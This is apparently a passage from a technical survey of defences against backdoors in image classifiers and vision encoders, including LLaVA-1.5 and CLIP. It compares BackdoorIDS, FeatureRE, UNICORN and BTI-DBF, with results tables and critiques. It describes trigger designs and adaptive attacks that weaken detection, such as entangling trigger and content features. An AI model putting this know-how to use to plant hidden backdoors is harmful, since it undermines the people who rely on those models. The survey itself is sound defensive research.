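*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more and more of the image instead of moving one square. It divides the image into a 16×16 grid and masks the cells one at a time in random order until three quarters are covered. The encoder processes every image in this sequence.

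Huang and colleagues expect a clean image's activations to drift gradually as content disappears. With a trigger, the activations should hardly change at first, because the encoder doesn't respond to the rest of the image, and then jump once too little of the trigger is left to have this effect. They call the first phase attention hijacking and the second attention restoration. Like Cognitive Distillation, the method relies on an active trigger suppressing everything else, but it doesn't require the trigger to be in one place.

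To find the jump, BackdoorIDS takes the first five sets of activations and computes the average cosine distance $\tilde P$ between them. It then clusters the whole sequence with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points within a given radius of each other, and sets the radius to $s\tilde P$. If the activations form more than one cluster, the defender flags the image. For a triggered image, $\tilde P$ is very small, so the radius is too small to link the activations before the jump to those after it.

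Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, with triggers in 5% of the test images. In the last two columns, every flagged image counts as one that the model failed to classify. LLaVA-1.5 is a language model that describes images, and its clean score measures caption quality rather than accuracy. All other values are percentages.

| Attack and encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
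| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 17.4 | 99.5 → 4.5 | 79.1 → 65.7 |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 82.8 | 19.2 | 83.1 → 7.6 | 75.0 → 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 99.6 → 6.9 | 57.5 → 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with vision transformer | 95.8 | 25.8 | 100.0 → 4.1 | 61.4 → 46.9 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 99.0 → 3.0 | 85.3 → 68.7 |

The last row is the most interesting because BadVision's trigger covers the whole image. Two earlier detectors, DeDe and PatchProcessing, caught 7% and 41% of these images. The Drupe attack is designed to keep the activations of triggered images close to those of clean ones, which may be why BackdoorIDS missed more of its images. About half of the Drupe images it missed didn't activate the backdoor.

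The false positives are a serious problem. In the Drupe test, BackdoorIDS flagged 523 triggered images and 2,138 clean ones, so four out of five alarms were false, even though 5% of the images had triggers. Triggers would be much rarer in most real uses, so an even larger share of alarms would be false. Huang and colleagues consider the loss of clean accuracy acceptable for the sake of security, but that seems doubtful when the detector can reject a quarter or more of ordinary inputs.

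Their further tests suggest that much of this comes from the default settings. With an 8×8 grid, false positives on the CLIP vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, but the detection rate also fell, from 95.8% to 86.4%. Estimating the radius from more than five sets of activations lowered false positives almost to zero and reduced detection only slightly, so the default of five is hard to understand. Huang and colleagues chose the scaling factor $s$ empirically, using 5 for the small networks and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, so the method still relies on some prior knowledge about the encoder.

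BackdoorIDS reports no comparison with TrojanDec, but each paper includes one nearly identical test. Both tests used BadEncoder with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a 10×10 patch, and classified photographs of house numbers. TrojanDec flagged 0.1% of clean images and missed no triggered ones, while BackdoorIDS flagged 17.4% and missed 4.2%. The patches had different patterns and each team tested its own method, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. TrojanDec looks clearly better for patch triggers, but only BackdoorIDS has results for triggers spread over the whole image.

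## FeatureRE and UNICORN, 2022 to 2023: masks over the trigger's activations

Detectors that judge single images, such as TrojanDec and BackdoorIDS, can catch a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger. Trigger inversion can expose it earlier, but most of the searches that followed Neural Cleanse look for a patch, and they often miss triggers that warp or recolour the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), proposed FeatureRE for such triggers. It still searches for a mask and a pattern, but over activations instead of pixels. (Neural Cleanse is the work of a different Wang.)

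### Why a small pixel mask misses a warp

Like an Instagram filter, WaNet's warp changes each pixel in a way that depends on the image, so no fixed patch can reproduce its effect. For example, the warp may turn a pixel beside an edge from black to white in one image and from white to black in another.

A pixel mask with intermediate values could roughly imitate a filter by tinting the whole image, but the mask would be large. On a 32×32 image, a mask of 0.3 everywhere has size 307, while a mask of 1 over a 4×4 patch has size 16. A test for unusually small masks would probably miss the larger one.

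Wang and colleagues tested several pixel-based detectors on 20 CIFAR-10 models with a filter as the trigger. K-Arm found none of the backdoors and TABOR found 5. ABS, which also searches for simple filters, found 13. On 20 models with WaNet backdoors, K-Arm found 9, TABOR found 3 and ABS found 11.

### Nearly fixed values on a few activations

A successful trigger sends almost any image to the target class. Once the trigger's activations are present, then, the other activations should hardly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues infer that the trigger sets a few activations to nearly the same values in every image, while the rest vary with the image's ordinary content. They write the set of all such activation lists as

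$$H=\{a:\ m\odot a=m\odot t\},$$

where the mask $m$ selects the trigger's activations and $t$ holds their values. They call $H$ a hyperplane. In the usual sense of the word, a hyperplane satisfies a single linear condition, so the name fits only if the mask selects one activation. If it selects $k$ of $d$ activations, $H$ has $d-k$ dimensions.

The argument doesn't quite establish that the trigger's activations have fixed values, because a network could also switch to the target class whenever they exceed some level. Wang and colleagues therefore examined real activations in ResNet-18 models with six different backdoors. They used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to an output, to pick the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor. In their plots, most triggered images had similar overall activation on these neurons, and clean images did not.

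The plots show only the length (norm) of the vector of selected activations, and different vectors can have the same length. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. UNICORN, a later paper by the same group, reports a more direct test on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. The group kept the part of the activations that responds to the trigger and took the rest from 100 random clean images. The model still chose the target class 95.3% of the time. This supports the claim that the rest hardly matters, though only for one attack on one kind of network.

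### How FeatureRE searches for the trigger

The defender splits the network at the last convolutional layer into $S_a$ and $S_b$, as before. A second network $F$ takes an image and returns an altered version of it. $F$ is a U-Net, a common design for networks that turn one image into another, so it can learn warps and colour changes as well as patches. For a candidate target class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, FeatureRE solves

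$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ S_b((1-m)\odot a+m\odot t)\big),\qquad t=\operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot S_a(F(X))\big),$$

where $a$ stands for the activations of a clean image. The formula inside $S_b$ is the patch formula of *BadNets* applied to activations: the defender averages the masked activations of the altered images and pastes the average into the activations of clean ones.

Without $F$, the optimizer could choose $t$ freely. Pixels have a fixed range, but activations don't, so a few huge values would probably be enough to force any class, even in a clean model. Computing $t$ from altered images restricts it to values that real images can produce. The search also has to satisfy three constraints:

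- The altered image must resemble the original. The mean squared difference between them, measured after the usual normalization of pixel values, can be at most 0.15.
- The masked activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. This keeps them close to $H$.
- The mask can cover at most 5% of the activations.

In each of up to 400 rounds, FeatureRE adjusts $F$ while holding the mask fixed, then adjusts the mask while holding $F$ fixed. A constraint adds a penalty to the loss only while the search violates it. After the search, the defender pastes $t$ into the activations of clean images, and FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the model assigns more than 80% of those images to $y_t$.

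This test doesn't check how the model classifies the altered images $F(x)$, and the loss doesn't require the model to assign them to the target class. $F$ may also change activations outside the mask. A search could therefore mark the right activations and still produce images that don't activate the backdoor.

FeatureRE's published algorithm repeats the search for every pair of target and source classes, with a new mask for each pair. CIFAR-10, with only ten classes, has 90 such pairs. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe the method as scanning labels, and they use the K-Arm scheduler to concentrate on the most promising ones. In either case, FeatureRE fits each mask for a particular candidate target class rather than fitting one for the whole model. The masks mark the trigger, though, not the features the model uses to recognize a class.

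FeatureRE also uses EX-RAY's symmetric feature differencing to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Wang and colleagues report no results without this step, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the inversion would produce by itself.

### An example with three activations

Suppose a network distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs, and an attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image. The first of three activations responds to an octagonal outline, the second to digits and the third to bent edges. The "stop" score is the first activation, and the "speed limit" score is the second plus twice the third. The numbers are invented.

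| Stop sign | Clean activations | After the warp | After pasting | "Stop" score | "Speed limit" score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close up | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 3.1 | 4, 0, 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Far away | 2, 0, 0 | 2.1, 0.1, 3.0 | 2, 0, 3 | 2 | 6 |
| With graffiti | 3, 1, 0 | 2.8, 1.2, 2.9 | 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 7 |

Suppose $F$ has learned the warp and the mask is (0, 0, 1). The third activation is then 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 on the altered images. Its average is 3 and its standard deviation is 0.08, well below the limit. Pasting a 3 into the third place changes all three answers to "speed limit", so the defender reports a backdoor. $H$ is the set of all lists of activations with a 3 in third place, which here is an ordinary plane in three-dimensional space.

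The constraints rule out solutions that would also work on a clean model. If $F$ could alter images freely, it could add digits to every sign, and a mask on the second activation would then change the answer. If the masked values could vary, $F$ might produce digits activations of 0, 6 and 12 on the three images. Pasting in their average, 6, would still change every answer, even though $F$ added no consistent trigger. If the mask could be any size, a mask of (1, 1, 1) would replace the whole sign with something else.

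### FeatureRE's results

Wang and colleagues gave the defender ten clean images per class. The table shows their main detection results, with accuracy in percent in the last three columns.

| Dataset and attack | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | FeatureRE | ABS | K-Arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, WaNet | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90 | 75 | 70 |
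| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 98 | 95 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 93 | 78 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95 | 58 | 55 |

FeatureRE's average accuracy was 93%. It improved most over the older methods on triggers that depend on the image, where those methods missed many backdoors. It did about as well as they did on the patch.

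Each method's number of false alarms is the same in all four CIFAR-10 rows, so Wang and colleagues probably used the same 20 clean models each time. If so, the four rows together show one false alarm in 20 clean models rather than four in 80.

The fourth dataset was a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the trigger was faint noise generated separately for each image. FeatureRE found four of the five backdoored models and flagged none of the five clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it also found nine of ten all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger makes the model label each class as the next one. It did worst on clean-label attacks, with 85% accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspect that these attacks mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, which would make the two hard for any mask to separate.

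The limits on the search didn't matter much. In a test on input-aware triggers, raising the limit on changes to the image from 0.15 to 0.35 increased the number of backdoored models detected from 19 to all 20, but also increased false alarms from 1 to 3. The choice of layer mattered more, since splitting the network at the last convolutional layer instead of the ninth raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 94.75%. Accuracy also fell considerably with fewer than ten clean images per class.

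To repair a model, the defender reverses the sign of every masked activation, without retraining. In the example, the close-up stop sign with the warp would go from (4, 0, 3.1) to (4, 0, −3.1), so the "speed limit" score would fall to −6.2. The clean sign has a 0 in third place, so it would not change. Over five combinations of dataset and attack, this repair lowered average attack success from 96.76% to 0.26%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. With the same ten images per class, two methods that retrain the model, NAD and I-BAU, left attack success at 40.1% and 7.3%.

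Those five combinations cover WaNet, filter and input-aware triggers. They don't include the ordinary all-to-one patch, which turned out to be an important omission.

### An attacker who mixes the features

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how FeatureRE works and controls the training. This attacker adds a term to the training loss that penalizes independence between the trigger's activations and the others. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. If the detector still flagged one clean model in 20, it would have found only about a third of the backdoored ones.

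This lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and attack success from 99.98% to 93.7%. Wang and colleagues see the drop as support for their view that a backdoor without separate features harms the model. They may be right, but a trigger that works 94% of the time is still dangerous.

### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is small

The same group widened the search a year later. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, start from the idea that a trigger which changes every pixel may be a small change in some other description of the image. For example, a regular wave pattern changes every pixel but takes up only one or two numbers in the image's frequency spectrum. They define a triggered image as

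$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big),$$

where $\phi$ translates the image into the other description and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back. If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is again the patch formula.

The defender doesn't know which description the attacker used, so UNICORN learns it. Two U-Nets, $P$ and $Q$, stand in for $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$. For each candidate target class, the defender minimizes

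$$\ell\big(y_t,f(\tilde x)\big)+w_1\lVert Q(P(x))-x\rVert+w_2\lVert m\rVert-w_3\,\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde x,x)+w_4L_{\text{dis}} .$$

The first term asks for triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The second makes $Q$ undo $P$. The third limits the mask to 10% of the learned space. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look, with 1 for identical images, and UNICORN requires at least 0.85. The last term involves a second mask, $m'$, over the activations:

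$$L_{\text{dis}}=\ell\big(y_t,\ S_b(m'\odot S_a(\tilde x)+(1-m')\odot S_a(x'))\big)+\lVert m'\rVert .$$

Here $x'$ is a different clean image. The model must still predict the target class when the activations inside $m'$ come from a triggered image and the rest come from $x'$. By default, $m'$ can cover 10% of the activations.

Gradient descent adjusts $P$, $Q$, $t$ and both masks together. Each weight $w$ is large while the search violates its constraint and 0 otherwise. UNICORN keeps FeatureRE's idea that the other activations shouldn't matter, but drops the explicit requirement that the trigger's activations have the same values in every image. Unlike FeatureRE, it also passes the whole triggered image through the model.

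The limit on $m$ restricts the search less than it would in Neural Cleanse, because $Q$ is a flexible network that can turn a small change in the learned space into a large change in the picture. When Wang and colleagues removed the SSIM requirement, the main content of the recovered images became hard to make out. Removing $L_{\text{dis}}$ lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94.3% to 64.6% in one set of models. Both rates are for test images that the search hadn't used, so $L_{\text{dis}}$ presumably prevents triggers that work only on the defender's few samples.

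Adding the activation mask to Neural Cleanse helped much less, raising detection accuracy against a filter trigger from 52.5% to 55%. The mask can't compensate for a search that can't represent the trigger.

### UNICORN's results and running time

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on nine network designs, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They again used ten clean images per class. The recovered triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average. On a CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor, UNICORN's trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse's. On BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image, the figures were 99.3% and 55.8%.

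UNICORN reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger for any class succeeds more than 90% of the time. Its detection accuracy was 95% on patches, 97.5% on a filter and 92.5% on WaNet, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each. Neural Cleanse reached 95%, 52.5% and 67.5%. The comparison leaves out FeatureRE, though the same group had published it the year before. In its own tests, FeatureRE had found 18 of 20 WaNet backdoors with one false alarm, the same result as UNICORN, so these figures don't show that UNICORN's more general search detects more backdoors than FeatureRE.

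These tests used a 5% poisoning rate for the patch, blended and filter attacks. Yang and colleagues later tested UNICORN at much lower rates.

UNICORN can also search an encoder for a trigger that makes images' activations similar to those of a reference image. Against BadEncoder, the recovered triggers succeeded 97.0% of the time in classifiers built on the encoder, almost as often as the attacker's own triggers. But Wang and colleagues used reference images for the three classes that the attacker had targeted, and a real defender would have to guess those classes.

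Both methods are slow. FeatureRE took about 9 minutes per CIFAR-10 model and 2.5 hours per model on the 200-class ImageNet set, even with the K-Arm scheduler. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, and more than 20 minutes per model in a comparison by Xu and colleagues.

### False alarms in a later test

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; a different Xu), which proposes another detector, tested both methods on new CIFAR-10 models. The team trained 20 models per attack and 20 clean ones for each of three network designs. The table combines the three designs, so each cell is out of 60 models.

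| Models flagged as backdoored | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues report average accuracies of 60.6%, 72.5% and 78.6%, but these averages give clean models only a sixth of the weight. If clean and backdoored models count equally, the three methods are almost level, at 76.3%, 76.8% and 73.8%. Neural Cleanse misses nearly half of the backdoors but raises no false alarms, while UNICORN finds 81% of the backdoors but flags a third of the clean models. One reason for UNICORN's false alarms may be that its rule uses only the recovered trigger's success rate, with no final check for natural triggers.

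In these reruns, the feature-based methods are still the only ones of the three that find many input-aware backdoors, but their results are well below those originally reported. As with Neural Cleanse, the people who reran them were proposing a replacement.

### How far the recovered triggers are from the real ones

Xu and colleagues object that FeatureRE and UNICORN often recover something other than the attacker's trigger. For an input-aware backdoor, they map the activations in two dimensions, and the samples from both methods fall in different places from the real poisoned images. Such maps distort distances, so the map alone is weak evidence, but Xu and colleagues also measured the distances.

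For each attack on CIFAR-10, they measured the distance between the activations of the recovered samples and those of the real poisoned ones. They also ran the recovered samples through the model and checked whether the class it predicted most often was the true target. They ran 50 trials per attack, five on each of ten models. The table gives the distance, then the percentage of trials that identified the correct target, which would be 10% by guessing.

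| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 8.20 / 100 | 22.52 / 82 | 18.34 / 100 |
| Blended | 6.49 / 100 | 33.10 / 92 | 2.19 / 96 |
| Label-consistent | 0.09 / 100 | 0.24 / 88 | 0.37 / 100 |
| WaNet | 0.41 / 16 | 0.85 / 18 | 0.50 / 86 |
| Input-aware | 0.09 / 18 | 0.13 / 22 | 0.09 / 18 |
| BppAttack | 11.75 / 16 | 11.79 / 16 | 12.38 / 34 |

FeatureRE's samples were farther from the real ones than Neural Cleanse's were in all six rows, even though Neural Cleanse can't represent a warp. UNICORN did better on WaNet, but its rate for that attack fell to 34% on GTSRB and 28% on ImageNet.

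The distance is hard to interpret, however. On input-aware triggers, Neural Cleanse has a small distance but still identifies the wrong class four times out of five. Xu and colleagues note this mismatch and leave it for later work. The UNICORN paper had made a similar comparison using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Its recovered triggers scored 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet and 0.69 for BppAttack, so they resembled the real ones but did not match them.

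The results for identifying the target class are more troubling, but they conflict with how well FeatureRE repairs the same kinds of model. The next table shows the attack success rate (%) after repair with FeatureRE, for all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Attack | Original paper | Xu and colleagues | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaNet | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
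| Input-aware | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 2.6 | 10.5 | not tested |
| Patch | not reported | 35.4 | 99.8 |
| Blended | not reported | 40.5 | 39.3 |
| BppAttack | not tested | 100 | 98.1 |

On WaNet and input-aware backdoors, all three groups found that reversing the masked activations removes the backdoor almost completely. This would be surprising if FeatureRE had found the wrong class about 80% of the time. A likely explanation is that its masks mark the right activations but its altered images don't activate the backdoor, since the search never requires them to. Another possibility is that the repair tests used the true target class. If the first explanation is right, the objection applies more to the altered images than to the masks.

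FeatureRE's repair fails on the patch, the simplest backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that FeatureRE and UNICORN depend on triggers that stand out strongly among the activations, and that patches and blended triggers don't stand out this way. To test this, they masked out the features needed for correct answers and measured the model's loss on clean images using the remaining features. The loss was 0.26 for a patch backdoor and 2.34 for WaNet. But BppAttack had the highest loss, 2.80, and FeatureRE's repair fails on it too, so how strongly a trigger stands out can't fully explain the failures.

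They also report that the repair has no effect on all-to-all attacks, which still succeed 84% to 92% of the time. That test is less informative, because they ran FeatureRE for only one target class when all ten were targets. In the original paper, the repair lowered the success rate of an all-to-all patch attack from 92.0% to 1.2%.

Xu and colleagues argue that FeatureRE and UNICORN search in the wrong order because they start with the trigger. The defender knows nothing about the trigger, so both methods have to assume a form for it and try every class as the target. BTI-DBF, the alternative from Xu and colleagues, first fits a mask to the ordinary content of clean samples and then looks for the trigger in what remains.

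## BTI-DBF, 2024: one mask for the features of all classes

The DBF in BTI-DBF stands for "decoupling benign features". Xu and colleagues do this by identifying the activations the model needs to classify the clean samples correctly. They expect the trigger to work mainly through the other activations.

### Fitting the mask, then the trigger

BTI-DBF splits the network after the last convolutional layer, as FeatureRE does, and fits one mask to clean samples of all classes together:

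$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is small if the model can classify the image from the activations that the mask keeps. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the objective pushes up the loss on the remaining activations, which should lead to wrong answers. Every mask value starts at 0. The defender doesn't have to choose in advance how many activations count as ordinary.

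In the second step, the mask stays fixed and the defender trains a U-Net $G$, which turns an image into an altered version of itself:

$$\min_{G}\ \sum_{x}\Big(\big\lVert (S_a(x)-S_a(G(x)))\odot m\big\rVert-\big\lVert (S_a(x)-S_a(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\rVert\Big),\qquad \lVert x-G(x)\rVert\le\tau .$$

The altered image should have nearly the same ordinary activations as the original, while its other activations should change as much as possible. The bound $\tau$, 0.3 by default, limits the distance between the two images. When the distance exceeds $\tau$, training ignores the two activation terms and only reduces the distance.

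This objective does not require a wrong answer, let alone a particular one. In the target-class trials described above, BTI-DBF still identified the right class 98% to 100% of the time for all six attacks on CIFAR-10. These included the input-aware attack, for which UNICORN identified the right class 18% of the time. On GTSRB and a 100-class ImageNet subset, BTI-DBF's rates were between 94% and 100%.

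The mask clearly contributed to this. When Xu and colleagues set it to 0 everywhere, so that every activation counted as suspect, the rates on CIFAR-10 fell to between 22% and 68%. The choice of layer also mattered. The search found the target of only 16% of input-aware backdoors when it used activations from the 15th layer of ResNet-18 instead of the 17th, which is the last convolutional layer.

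BTI-DBF is fast because it doesn't repeat the search for each class. It took about 60 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, while UNICORN took more than 20 minutes in the same comparison.

### Unlearning and purification

Xu and colleagues built two defences on the generator. The first, BTI-DBF (U), retrains the model's weights $w$ so that the recovered trigger no longer has any effect:

$$\min_w\ \sum_{(x,y)}L(f_w(x),y)+L(f_w(G(x)),y)+\lVert S_a(x)-S_a(G(x))\rVert .$$

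The defender retrains the model to classify both the clean image and its altered version correctly and to give them similar activations. The defender then fits a new mask and a new generator to the retrained model and repeats the procedure, for five rounds in all.

The second defence, BTI-DBF (P), does not change the model. It trains another U-Net, the purifier, to undo what $G$ does, so that the model classifies the purified image correctly and the image resembles the original in both its pixels and its activations. The same requirements apply to clean images, since the purifier would otherwise distort them. From the second round on, $G$ learns to generate triggers that survive purification, and the purifier then learns to remove those as well. In use, every image passes through the purifier before the model classifies it.

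Xu and colleagues tested both defences on ResNet-18, using 5% of the training images as clean samples. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Unlearning | Purification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.8 / 99.9 | 92.0 / 1.4 | 90.3 / 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 93.1 / 97.3 | 91.6 / 7.9 | 89.1 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.5 / 99.6 | 90.8 / 0.9 | 89.1 / 1.6 |
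| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 94.1 / 99.4 | 91.9 / 1.2 | 90.2 / 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 93.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 5.0 | 89.4 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet, patch | 73.2 / 100 | 70.5 / 7.6 | 68.6 / 7.9 |
| ImageNet, blended | 72.4 / 100 | 71.1 / 5.4 | 68.9 / 1.4 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 74.4 / 99.9 | 70.4 / 3.4 | 69.4 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet, input-aware | 73.8 / 99.8 | 69.9 / 5.5 | 69.5 / 9.4 |
| ImageNet, BppAttack | 63.3 / 99.8 | 60.7 / 8.6 | 60.0 / 6.3 |

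On GTSRB, either defence reduced attack success to 1.1% or less and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.9 points. Against the label-consistent attack, attack success was 1.1% with one defence and just over 4% with the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which. Both defences also reduced the success of all-to-all attacks to at most 5.7%, which makes sense because the method doesn't need to identify a target class.

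BTI-DBF's advantage over older repair methods was largest on ImageNet. I-BAU, one of the retraining methods from the FeatureRE comparison, brought attack success below 10% in every test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and on GTSRB it kept more clean accuracy than BTI-DBF's unlearning. On ImageNet, I-BAU failed against all five attacks. Against the blended trigger, it lowered clean accuracy by 19 points and left attack success at 98%.

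Repeating the procedure accounted for much of the drop in attack success. After a single round of unlearning on CIFAR-10, the patch still succeeded 21.5% of the time, the blended trigger 31.8% and BppAttack 42.3%. Five rounds of unlearning without the mask left success rates between 16.5% and 84.4%, depending on the attack. Purification depended less on the mask, and without it attack success still fell below 10% for four of the six attacks.

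Neither defence determines whether a model is backdoored, and a reviewer complained that the paper showed no detection results. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues replied that accurate triggers lead to better repairs. They measured how often the target class was identified only on backdoored models, so their rates don't measure false alarms. Their published code has programs for inversion, unlearning and purification, but none for detection. Others have nevertheless used BTI-DBF as a detector, and Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) list it as one in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

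### Attackers who mix trigger and content

Xu and colleagues also tried several attacks on CIFAR-10 that make the model use the same activations for the trigger and for ordinary content.

In Adap-Blended, the attacker gives some of the altered training images their correct labels, which brings the activations of triggered and clean images closer together. Attack success fell from 81.5% to 1.9% after unlearning and to 4.8% after purification. In a second test, the attacker fitted the BTI-DBF mask to a model with a patch backdoor, then retrained the model so that the activations outside the mask could also classify clean images. Unlearning lowered attack success to 0.8%, and purification lowered it to 5.3%. This second test is weaker than it may appear, because the attacker fitted the mask only once, before retraining, and never trained against the new mask that the defender fits to the retrained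 model.

The composite attack, which uses ordinary content from other classes as its trigger, succeeded at most 4.5% of the time after either defence. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate mask values, which they believe can separate trigger from content even where the two share neurons. That explanation is doubtful, because a weight of 0.5 splits an activation into two halves that contain the same mixture of both. The repeated retraining seems a more likely reason.

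One reviewer doubted that the method could handle a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a faint chessboard pattern. Xu and colleagues tested that pattern, and attack success fell from 100% to 2.1% with purification and to 0% with unlearning. Later results for image-wide triggers are less favourable. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with BTI-DBF, found that the method recovered a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, but that for a blended trigger it produced a pattern quite different from the real one and purified the images poorly. *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes an attack with a dense pattern, reports that BTI-DBF failed to recover that pattern on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class ImageNet subset.

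### Why the mask can fill up with ones

In the *BAN* paper, Xu, Liu and colleagues make the most specific criticism, which is that the BTI-DBF objective doesn't limit the size of the mask. If every mask weight is 1, the first term keeps all the model's activations, so the model classifies clean images well. The second term uses the inverse mask, which removes every activation, so the model can only guess. This mask does well on both terms without separating benign features from backdoor features.

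The second step then fails too. If $m$ is 1 everywhere, $1-m$ is 0 everywhere, and the generator's objective reduces to $\lVert S_a(x)-S_a(G(x))\rVert$. A generator that returns every image unchanged brings this to 0, so minimizing the objective doesn't require finding a trigger.

Xu, Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the result by writing as though optimizing the objective must always end this way. A model that spreads its probability evenly over $K$ classes has a loss of $\ln K$, and a confidently wrong model has a higher loss. The optimizer therefore improves the objective by leaving out an activation that favors a wrong class.

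A single mask for all classes tends to keep nearly everything, because most activations help with some class. In the four-activation example from the beginning, a clean stop sign has activations (3, 2, 1, 0). Suppose the mask keeps the outline and the red face. If the stop sign is the only sample, the objective is −1.31 with the digits left out and −0.67 with the digits kept, so the optimizer leaves them out. Adding a speed-limit sign with activations (0, 0, 3, 0) changes the total to −0.66 with the digits left out and −1.32 with the digits kept, so the optimizer keeps them.

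Xu, Liu and colleagues add a penalty on the mask's size:

$$\min_m\ L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),y\big)-L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here, $\lambda_1=0.75$. The masks have 8,192 values, so $\lambda_1$ presumably multiplies their average, since a plain sum would be much larger than the two losses. BTI-DBF with this mask is the "repaired" version in the table below. The first two columns give the mask's size as a percentage of the maximum, apparently for one model per attack. The others give how many of 20 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 were flagged.

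| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Mask size, with penalty | BTI-DBF | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean models) | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 98.3 | 27.6 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended | 99.1 | 25.4 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet | 94.0 | 90.3 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 96.4 | 96.4 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 88.6 | 87.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The original method did worst on the two attacks whose masks were closest to all ones, and best on BppAttack, whose mask left out the most. This fits the diagnosis fairly well, but so few masks make it a weak test.

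These detection rates are hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which BTI-DBF named the right target class for every patch and blended backdoor on CIFAR-10. A generator that changes nothing couldn't have done that, so the mask can't have collapsed completely in those experiments. Part of the gap may come from BAN's different criterion, which required a verdict on each model, but the removal results differ too. After BTI-DBF's unlearning, BAN reports an attack success rate of 100% for the blended trigger, while the original paper reported 7.9%. The blended noise was twice as strong in the BAN experiments, and the two teams trained their models differently. Still, the result in *REFINE* suggests that the trouble with blended triggers is real, although that paper also proposes a replacement for BTI-DBF.

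### What the penalty changes

With the penalty, the patch and blended masks shrank to about a quarter of the maximum but still didn't separate ordinary content from the trigger. For the patch model, the loss on clean images was 0.21 using the activations that the mask kept and 0.26 using the rest, so the model could classify clean images almost equally well from either part. Detection probably improved because the generator could now change many activations without increasing its loss, whether or not they belonged to the trigger.

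Xu, Liu and colleagues also used the loss outside the mask, as described above, to judge how strongly a trigger stands out. But guessing evenly among ten classes already gives a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The masks for WaNet and input-aware triggers leave out only 10% and 4% of the total weight, so their losses of 2.34 and 2.25 could come from an almost empty input. Xu, Liu and colleagues make this point about the patch model's high loss without the penalty, and it seems to apply here as well. Only BppAttack, at 2.80, is clearly above the guessing level.

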